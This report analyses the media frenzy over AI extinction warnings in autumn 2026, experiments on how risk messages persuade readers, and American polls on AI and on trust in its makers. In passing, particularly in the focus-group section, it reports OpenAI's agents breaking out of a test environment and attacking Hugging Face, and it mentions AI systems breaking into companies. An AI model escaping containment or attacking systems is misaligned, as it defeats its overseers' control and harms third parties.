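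The first two clues will both point to danger four times in nine if the danger is real (2/3 × 2/3) and one time in nine if it is not (1/3 × 1/3). The same unanimous crowd can therefore form in either case, and the last 998 people in it add no evidence. Anyone who wants to know whether the warning is true has to examine the original clues. Lichtenberg makes the same point about Coxon, arguing that his huge audience does not make him more credible than Hinton or Sharma.

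Several features of that September fit the theory. Coxon presented no new data, and told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He was concerned about what competition would lead to. Reporters also follow one another. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, Charlie Warzel, a technology writer at The Atlantic, describes a "swarming effect" in which journalists feel the whole world is discussing something because their own social media feeds are.

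But the theory is easy to apply after the fact, since almost any big story involves repetition. It also cannot explain why this post set off a cascade when Sharma's did not, except by luck. Lichtenberg accepts that luck may be part of the answer, because a cascade can depend on which accounts happen to share a post first. He also notes that a cascade would be easier to start with an audience already angry about data centres.

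Zvi's *AI #189* calls the same events a "preference cascade", in which people who have been hiding a view voice it once they see that others share it. This fits the AI researchers well, since Coxon said he heard them express fear in private and Hubinger then did so in public. For everyone else, the two accounts lead to different predictions. If people had been hiding their fear, anonymous surveys from before September should already show it, whereas an availability cascade would have created much of it that month.

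### Complaints about the coverage

The science writer Philip Ball complained in Prospect that there had been "remarkably" little questioning of where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. He argued that journalists assumed the people who make the technology must know best. Ball quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In her view, reporters treat anyone from the industry with awe, whether that person is enthusiastic or terrified, and put critics in a "sceptics box" or leave them out. Brennen and colleagues similarly found in 2019 that ties to a company helped researchers get into the news far more than scientific standing did.

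*Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026) was much ruder. Bode, a technology journalist, wrote that Coxon and others had provided "zero evidence", that four months at Anthropic was barely long enough to learn the lunch menu, and that the panic helped companies exaggerate what their software can do. The complaint about evidence is fair, but the lunch menu joke leaves out Coxon's time at OpenAI. Bode also says Coxon claimed that software has become sentient and escaped control. The thread did not mention sentience and was mainly about systems that do not exist yet.

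The Irish Times published several sceptical pieces in four days. Mark O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, argued that apocalyptic ideas feed the hype and help the industry raise money. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, thought the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) consulted the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, who objects to treating predictions as facts. In one study, nine forecasters gave a 30.5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200. In another, 89 forecasters and experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent. Véliz thinks estimates that far apart reveal very little about the world. The headline also gets the forecast's date wrong, because Hubinger had said within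 a decade, which would be 2036.

Critics on the right mostly objected to the volume of coverage and to bias in it. Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026), a column by Kurtz, described a "tidal wave" of coverage by journalists who had little idea how serious the threat was. Kurtz thought the number of stories created a sense of crisis, but did not accuse most of the media of joining the doomsayers. Fox had itself given Coxon airtime the day after he resigned. A second column, Fox News' *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026), accused the broadcasters of offering "forecasts, not facts". Bonilla, who writes for the conservative media monitor NewsBusters, criticised ABC and NBC for echoing hysteria but praised CBS for letting viewers decide.

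Forlini (2026), a reporter who covers AI every day, raised a different objection in Fortune, writing that Coxon's warning left people anxious and gave them no idea what to do. The thread did contain proposals, but they were for companies, governments and other researchers.

People who defended the coverage mostly argued that the subject deserved it. Anita Chabria, who wrote the Los Angeles Times column, called the 10 percent figure arbitrary and quoted Hinton's admission that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. She still thought the attention was useful, because it had pushed legislators to discuss rules they had long avoided, and because AI systems were already breaking into companies. Warzel defended reporters on narrower grounds, arguing that their job includes asking about extraordinary statements that an industry's most prominent people make about their own product.

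The coverage was also less uniform than its harshest critics suggest. The same week the Journal made Coxon famous, it described extinction as "a fringe opinion among industry experts". Ramkumar explained on PBS that the scenario depended on future systems that improve themselves, and that people who fear it do not necessarily think it likely. Ball's criticism is stronger than Bode's because it concerns whom reporters treat as experts, and reporting insiders' views accurately does not answer it.

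### From October to December

Some coverage questioned motives before the alarm had faded. PBS raised the issue on September 9, the day after the post. A week later, Townhall's *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (2026) reported that two of the three journalists who wrote TIME's cover story were affiliated with the Tarbell Center, which runs fellowships for journalists and has ties to Dustin Moskovitz's donor network. It also reported that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship from a Moskovitz project in 2022. Townhall, a conservative site, conceded that none of this shows the concerns are unfounded. By September 24, Bode was writing of the "tail end" of the news cycle.

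Without a count of stories, the best continuous record of the following weeks is Zvi's newsletter. It reflects the interests of one blogger who sides with the advocates, so it shows which events were competing for attention but not how much space newspapers gave them. Around October 1, *AI #188* opened with new models from Google and OpenAI and a White House agreement on AI safety signed by technology companies. Zvi covered the congressional hearings and the attacks on safety advocates in a separate post the next day. A week later the main news was that OpenAI had solved 90 prominent open problems in mathematics, though Zvi also reported another resignation and that OpenAI had fired three of its safety staff. In late October, *AI #191* led with a wave of cyberattacks and a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, and *AI #192* led with Anthropic's plan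 to sell shares to the public.

Money became a bigger subject in November. When AI shares fell sharply early that month, Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction, but did not list extinction among their worries. Zvi's issue of November 26, *AI #196*, put the falling market near the top, along with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but also had a section on senators calling for action on AI. The danger of AI was still in the news, but it was now one AI story among several, and often appeared in stories about hacking or legislation.

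Felix Simon, who studies news media and AI at Oxford, has described a cycle in which coverage of a new technology splits into utopian and dystopian stories, becomes more nuanced after some months, and then cools. Coverage in the autumn of 2026 fit this cycle only loosely. Thoughtful criticism appeared within two weeks, alongside the most alarming stories, and some later commentary was weary. *AI apocalypse?* (2026), the October 26 language column in The Irish Times, presented the end of the world as one of humanity's oldest refrains.

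In *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, published in the same newspaper on December 6, Jennifer O'Connell (2026) complained that the people issuing warnings never name a project to shut down or a person to punish. The latest "doomsday klaxon", as the newspaper put it, was an appeal from technology companies to adopt post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers), which came with specific instructions, unlike most warnings about AI.

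## What risk headlines and messages do to the people who read them

In September 2026, tens of millions of people read that AI might kill them. Critics of such warnings fear that they distract readers from the harm AI does now, while many advocates hope they will win public support. View and search counts cannot show who is right, because people who choose to read about extinction may differ from those who do not. Experiments assign readers to messages at random, so later differences between the groups probably come from the reading. The experiments on AI risk suggest that warnings make catastrophe seem somewhat more likely and do not consistently reduce concern about present harms. Messages about jobs and children seem better at persuading people to act. Researchers do not yet know whether warnings make people dislike the advocates.

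### The distraction hypothesis

Nature's editors argued in 2023 that talk of doomsday distracts people from the damage AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the distraction hypothesis and tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had another 4,800 Americans in June.

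Participants in three of the groups each read five headlines with a short lead text. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about the benefits of AI, while a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of The New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

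Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, mainly on how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If the distraction hypothesis is right, people who have just read about extinction should rate immediate risks lower than people who have read nothing.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. With 69 tests and no real effects, three or four results would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance (69 × 0.05 = 3.45). Adjusted p-values are higher to allow for this. The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the scale.

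| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
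| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

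The headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7 percent of the distance from one end to the other. Six of the seven results for immediate risks were positive, the opposite of what distraction would produce, though only one of the six remained significant after correction.

The only sign of distraction is the remaining result, from Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate risks would have less impact. The adjusted p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold, which is a weak reason to ignore the finding. Study 3 is a better reason because it had more participants, asked them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, and found a slight difference in the other direction.

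The article's title therefore slightly overstates its results. Hoes spoke more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

In all four groups of Study 3, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. But they rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact, even though extinction would be far worse than biased software. Many may not have taken the existential scenarios literally.

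These experiments test whether individual readers are distracted. Participants can rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. The editors of Nature also worried about which researchers governments would consult, which cannot be tested by surveying readers. Distraction within the news seems unlikely, at least until late 2024, because existential risk appeared in just under 3 percent of the AI articles that Allaham and colleagues collected.

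### How far a warning changes people's minds

Other researchers have used longer material than five headlines, including whole articles, videos and a public lecture. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, by Johanna, describes an experiment with 1,200 Americans for a master's dissertation at Oxford. Participants read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk or, in the control group, none of them. One article focused on the dangers, another focused on promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

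The frightening article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most. Among its readers, 9 percent called the risk extremely high, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to call the risk extremely low. They found this article less credible than the others, which weakened its effect. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

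Support for a federal agency to regulate AI was higher in all three groups that read an article than in the control group. It was highest after the hopeful article, apparently because those readers were more confident that regulation would work, but the differences between the articles were not significant. Johanna advises caution because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each emotion, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results.

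*The effectiveness of AI existential risk communication* (Georgiadis, 2023) tested actual news articles and videos. Ten groups of 50 Americans or Dutch people each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, before and after seeing one item. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and videos had more effect than articles. The study had no control group, so part of the rise may reflect participants guessing what the researchers wanted. The Existential Risk Observatory, which ran the study, wants the public to know about these risks. One of the study's measures recorded "no effect" when a participant's estimate fell, so it could not detect a warning that backfired.

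*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) has the same problems. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections gathered from colleagues, before the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed anonymous surveys before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if its developers went largely unimpeded.

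The mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but that overstates the change because people chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Most people did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Newcomers may have found the argument convincing because it was new to them, or because they were less able to spot its weaknesses.

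This audience can reveal little about hostility. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and they would include anyone the talk annoyed enough to leave early. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to come and may have felt pressure to give higher answers. Soares also gave the talk and co-wrote the study.

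News stories often include a reply to a warning, so readers rarely see the warning alone. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a casual poll of about 570 Americans, who estimated the risk before and after reading one argument. In the first round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 of 40 participants lowered their estimates, often while calling the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised them. In the main round, with 500 people and no counterarguments, 20 percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 points.

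The first round comes closest to a backfire in these studies, but it is weak evidence of one because the participants worried less after reading reasons to worry less. Much of the change may also have been noise. As a check, AI Impacts gave some people an "argument" that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did poorly at raising estimates, yet participants found it more compelling than most of the real arguments.

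### Best-worst scaling

Moving someone's estimate by a few points does little for a campaign if that person never acts. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey, conducted on October 20 and 21, 2025, covered 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

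The method is best-worst scaling, which market researchers also call MaxDiff. Each question shows four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picks the most and least compelling. This avoids a common problem with ratings, where people tend to give everything a high score.

Each person answered 15 questions, so the survey displayed messages 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 times. Dividing by 18 gives about 3,540 showings for each message. A simple score is:

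score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

If people chose a message as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times, its score would be (1,200 − 700) ÷ 3,540, or about 0.14. Scores range from −1, if everyone always chose the message as worst, to 1, if everyone always chose it as best. If people picked at random, each message would be chosen as best and as worst about 885 times each, for a score of about zero.

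Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the 18 scores must average about zero. Some messages will score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive. A low score means that people found other messages more compelling, but it does not show that the message put them off AI safety or made them hostile to anyone.

Messages about jobs ranked as the most persuasive, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk were more likely to be among the least persuasive, with existential risk last. Trippenbach and colleagues say in their summary that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme across all demographic groups, but in their detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

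With only three messages per theme, one unpopular message can pull down a theme's average. The mental health theme would have averaged zero without a message that people disliked, in which the speaker found AI a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. The jobs result also needs some care, because people in focus groups worried about losing work but rarely saw politics as the answer, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

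Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations with a stake in how people talk about AI, including the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk. They believe existential risk is real, so they had no obvious reason to want it to come last. But the result supports the strategy they recommend, which is to campaign on jobs and children in the hope that the resulting rules, such as safety tests and independent audits, also make catastrophe less likely. They admit that such a campaign might achieve only age limits on chatbots.

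Messages about jobs also do well in a different kind of test. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) draws on experiments that measured how much each of more than 1,000 social media videos increased support for Democrats. Videos that combined AI with economic populism did better than videos on other topics. Unlike best-worst scaling, this method can show whether a video has any effect at all. But the example the firm published also promises a guaranteed job, free healthcare and protection from losing one's home, so its effect may not come from the warning about AI. It also opens with the claim that AI is projected to eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. That figure has no credible basis, according to *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a critique from the technology policy think tank ITIF.

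### Death, exponential growth and personal experience

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why talk of extinction fails to mobilise people. One is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they cling harder to their existing beliefs and dismiss the message. If so, people would notice a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" at first but soon reject it.

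Another is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Something that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years, but most people guess far less. Scenarios such as *AI 2027* depend on AI improving itself faster and faster, so they feel unrealistic to readers who expect steady progress.

The last is the self-reference effect, which means that people remember and engage with information better when they can connect it to their own lives. Nobody has lived through a machine takeover, but a parent can easily imagine losing a child. Public searches about AI and suicide surged in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

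All three effects come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues say they have no direct experimental evidence that the effects explain reactions to AI risk. Their own ranking fits the first effect badly and the self-reference effect much better. Weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death, and the children theme made focus groups think of teenagers who had killed themselves, yet both ranked above existential risk.

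The events of September 2026 were a rough test of all three. Jacob Coxon's post, as quoted by Mills, directly reminded readers of death by saying that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic in which the odds of extinction became a "gut-level question" for millions of ordinary people.

This counts against the strongest version of the death-avoidance argument, in which Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that much of the population might be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. A permanent feature of human psychology also does not easily explain why Coxon's warning spread when others did not, since, as Lichtenberg points out, people had heard the message before.

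But terror management theory allows for a burst of attention followed by rejection, so the number of views does not refute it. Trippenbach and colleagues were interested in lasting political action, which is different from two weeks of alarm. They had cited low numbers of searches for "AI extinction" as evidence that the public was not engaged, but had also warned that search figures are volatile and may not predict sustained action. Searches about AI killing everyone then rose steeply in September, and the same warning applies to that rise, even though it favours the advocates.

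Exponential growth bias is barely relevant here because Coxon gave a date, so readers did not have to work out how fast AI might improve.

The best evidence on the need for a concrete example comes from just before the September wave. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August, in which people turned a dial to react as they listened to a script. The July script said listeners should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced this argument with the story of OpenAI's agents breaking out of a test environment and attacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed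 plausible.

Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including an admission that the subject sounds like Hollywood, and gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown. But the direction of the effect makes sense. It suggests a small correction to Trippenbach and colleagues. People may need a real example more than a personal one, since a break-in at a software company is no closer to most people's lives than extinction is. The availability heuristic, the mental shortcut behind availability cascades, would explain this, and Trippenbach and colleagues mention it as a reason that stories of actual harm work.

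### Who gives the warning

The July focus groups also suggest that the heads of AI companies are poor messengers to conservatives. The AI Impacts poll is consistent with this, since the argument from expert opinion did worse than any other at raising people's estimates. Advocates often use this argument, including in the 2023 statement on extinction.

The poll result has another possible explanation. Participants started with an average estimate of 24 percent, and the argument told them that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5 percent. One reader of the results suggested that people may have moved towards the experts' number. If so, they lowered their estimates because they trusted the experts.

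The label advocates choose for their cause can also affect how people respond. In *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, a set of studies by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, people consistently liked the term "longtermism" (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority) less than other labels, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" was relatively popular. But disliking an abstract word is much milder than being hostile to a person.

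### Testing for a backlash

A warning causes a backlash if people who receive it end up more hostile to the advocates, or less willing to limit AI, than they would otherwise have been. Showing this would take an experiment with at least four randomly chosen groups:

- One reads an article that has nothing to do with AI.
- One reads a warning of extinction from a named AI safety advocate.
- One reads a warning from the same advocate about an immediate harm, such as fraud.
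- One reads the same warning of extinction from someone outside the movement, such as a retired general.

Everyone would then rate how much they like and trust AI safety advocates and say whether they support particular limits on AI. If readers of the advocate's extinction warning liked advocates less than readers of the unrelated article did, that would be a backlash. Comparing them with the fraud group would show whether the topic of extinction caused it, and comparing them with the general's readers would show whether the messenger did. The researchers would need to examine the spread of responses as well as the average, because a warning could win over many people while making a few furious. They would also need to ask again some weeks later, since terror management theory predicts that rejection follows the initial attention.

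Nobody seems to have tested experimentally how warnings about AI risk affect people's views of those who give them. Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes, including feelings toward AI and willingness to sign a petition, but none concerned the people who give the warnings. Experiments on protest tactics do measure opinions of the protesters, but they test the effect of disruption, not of a warning. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* suggests that comparing AI to nuclear war or pandemics "might provoke backlash". This hypothesis is based on written comments from people who rejected the 2023 statement, many of whom objected only to the comparison and might still support action on AI.

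Johanna's experiment comes closest to testing for a backlash. All three articles, including the most frightening one, increased support for regulation compared with the control group. This is evidence against a backlash over policy, at least immediately after reading, but readers may have come to favour regulation and still disliked the people who asked for it.

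## What polls say about AI, its makers and those who warn about it

Experiments can show whether a warning changes people's minds, but measuring how many people dislike AI, its makers or safety advocates requires a poll. American pollsters asked about AI often in 2026 and found widespread dislike of the technology, even wider distrust of the people who run AI companies, and strong support for safety rules. They asked almost nothing about the people who campaign for those rules.

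### How opinion of AI has moved

Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated a question from April 2025 in the same words, asking American adults whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm rose from 44 percent to 55 percent by March 2026. Most of the increase seems to have come from people who previously had no opinion, because the share expecting more good fell only from 38 to 34 percent. Americans also used AI more over the same period, with the share who had researched a topic with it rising from 37 to 51 percent.

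Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, ChatGPT's first year. That share was down to 31 percent in 2025 but rose to 39 percent in 2026. Although the overall figure is now close to its 2023 level, among adults under 30 it has risen from 30 percent to 47 percent. Gallup's numbers are lower than Quinnipiac's, probably because Gallup also lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 percent chose in 2026.

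More than half of Americans now feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021, according to Pew Research Center polling cited in The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026).

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos began asking about AI's effect on society in March 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on their online poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on September 20. In that poll, 39 percent thought the effect was negative and 11 percent thought it was positive. The negative share was the highest so far, up from 36 percent in August, though the poll's margin of error is 3 points.

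In October, Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post. Fifty-seven percent said AI was bad for society and 42 percent said it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in three weeks. Half of those in the Reuters poll were unsure or did not answer, whereas almost everyone in the October poll picked a side.

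The many extinction stories published in September had little visible effect on these general judgements. When Quinnipiac repeated its question about daily life at the end of that month, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, two points fewer than in March. People had noticed the news. In the Reuters poll, 69 percent said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown.

*People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats* (Angelo, 2026) describes an NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters, which ran from February 27 to March 3 and compared AI with other things people dislike. Twenty-six percent of voters viewed AI positively and 46 percent viewed it negatively. This net rating of minus 20 points was worse than that of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out President Trump's deportations, although more voters viewed ICE negatively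 (56 percent). AI's net rating was worse because fewer voters viewed it positively. More than a quarter had neither a positive nor a negative view of AI.

People also think AI is worse for society than for themselves. In the October Ipsos poll, respondents split almost evenly on whether AI was good or bad for them personally. Gallup found that 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs within ten years. But *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that only 27 percent of workers worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier.

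These figures are all American, and Americans are more pessimistic about AI than most. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* draws on surveys in more than 30 countries and finds that majorities in most of them think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. People in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

### How many people fear extinction

Three polls from the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation asked about human extinction and produced very different headlines. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Politico's poll of 2,064 adults, conducted from September 13 to 15, asked respondents to choose a level of risk. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought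 AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. In the October Ipsos poll, 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction.

The results are similar once the answers are split up, although an advocate could quote the 73 percent and a sceptic the 17 percent. Quinnipiac's 73 percent consists of 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. In Politico's poll, 37 percent chose one of the two highest levels of risk. Roughly a third of Americans therefore seem to regard extinction as a serious danger, and about another third are uneasy about it.

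Being concerned about extinction is also different from predicting it. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent can reasonably be very concerned, and the word "potentially" makes it even easier to say yes. The 17 percent who called extinction almost certain were far more pessimistic than Evan Hubinger, whose estimate of more than 10 percent had alarmed the press a few days before. Some of these respondents may have been expressing a general dislike of AI.

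When people compare the dangers of AI, they rank extinction low. In the October Ipsos poll, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent of it eliminating many jobs, and 54 percent of it increasing inequality, with extinction last. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI agents doing so on their own. This is awkward for advocates who mainly warn about loss of control, although a third of the country is still a large audience for them.

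### Slowing down and stopping

A majority of Americans want AI to develop more slowly. In the Reuters poll, 55 percent said a slowdown would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) concluded from its own September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

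Support for a pause or a ban depends heavily on what other options people are given. The clearest evidence comes from an advocacy group, the AI Policy Institute, whose *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) offered 1,007 likely voters several pairs of policies. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) asked 2,000 adults about a pause. It was conducted for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

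| Poll | Choices | Share for a stop, pause or ban |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, keep the same pace, or speed up | 30% |
| Politico, reported by The Blaze, September 2026 | Pause development, or continue | 48% |
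| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |

Support for a pause is high when the only alternative is to do nothing and low when the poll offers an option in between. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47 percent preferred to slow down, 14 percent chose the current pace and 5 percent chose going faster, as El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports. Many people who support a pause in one poll would probably settle for regulation in another.

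The results of the two advocacy polls warrant some caution. Before asking about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette told respondents that many AI researchers think it could arrive within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts. The description also mentioned "enormous benefits", but the prospect of such rapid progress is a reason to choose a cautious answer. The AI Policy Institute asked people to agree or disagree with statements, and 86 percent agreed with one demanding an off switch for the most powerful systems. Such questions tend to inflate support because some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement.

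The AI Policy Institute's results on age also conflict with the other polls. It found that concern about AI's risks rises from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those 65 and older, while Gallup, Ipsos and the Associated Press all found younger adults more negative. The questions and samples differ, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflict.

Independent pollsters get much the same results on regulation as the advocates do. Voters surveyed by the AI Policy Institute preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it.

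### Trust in the people who make AI

Quinnipiac's September poll found that 45 percent of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent had not much, and only 3 percent had a lot. Americans trust ordinary businesses that use AI only a little more. Gallup found that 27 percent trusted them a lot or somewhat to use it responsibly, down from 31 percent a year earlier.

In August 2026, CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to handle AI responsibly. According to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭 Alex Karp不信任率高達 81% 居首* (2026), Alex Karp of the data company Palantir did worst, with 81 percent distrusting him, and about 70 percent distrusted each of Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Elon Musk. Euronews (2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella did best, though 65 percent still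 distrusted him.

About 75 percent distrusted Dario Amodei, slightly more than distrusted Altman or Musk. This is the closest any of these polls comes to rating a prominent person who warns about AI. It suggests that the warnings had not earned Amodei much trust among young people, at least before he called for a slowdown in September. But he also runs a large AI company and is less famous than Musk or Zuckerberg, so the figure cannot show what people thought of the warnings. In a post that month, quoted in Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026), Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and said that its causes go back decades.

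The distrust extends to the rules that AI companies propose. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults in June, found that 43 percent thought the industry's proposed regulations were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while only 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. The 43 percent were in effect worried about regulatory capture, in which rules serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Most respondents still supported regulation itself, and 89 percent wanted independent reviews of the most powerful systems before release.

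### The missing question about advocates

Pollsters have asked Americans what they think of Altman, ICE, the Pope and the comedian Stephen Colbert. But none of the 2026 national polls described here included questions about PauseAI, ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, effective altruism, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Geoffrey Hinton or Jacob Coxon, and no others from that year seem to have done so. Nobody can therefore tell from polls how many Americans dislike AI safety advocates, or whether the number rose after September.

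The nearest substitute comes from a survey for the Future of Life Institute, in which Bryson Gillette asked people whom they trust most for guidance on AI safety. AI researchers at universities and international bodies came first. AI researchers at nonprofits were also among the trusted sources, while a fifth of respondents trusted nobody. These results are mildly encouraging for the advocates, but "AI researchers at nonprofits" could mean Yudkowsky's colleagues or people like Merve Hickok, who work on fairness and are often critical of the advocates. That category also leaves out campaigners who are not researchers. A list of trusted sources cannot measure hostility, because someone who leaves a group off the list may never have heard of it.

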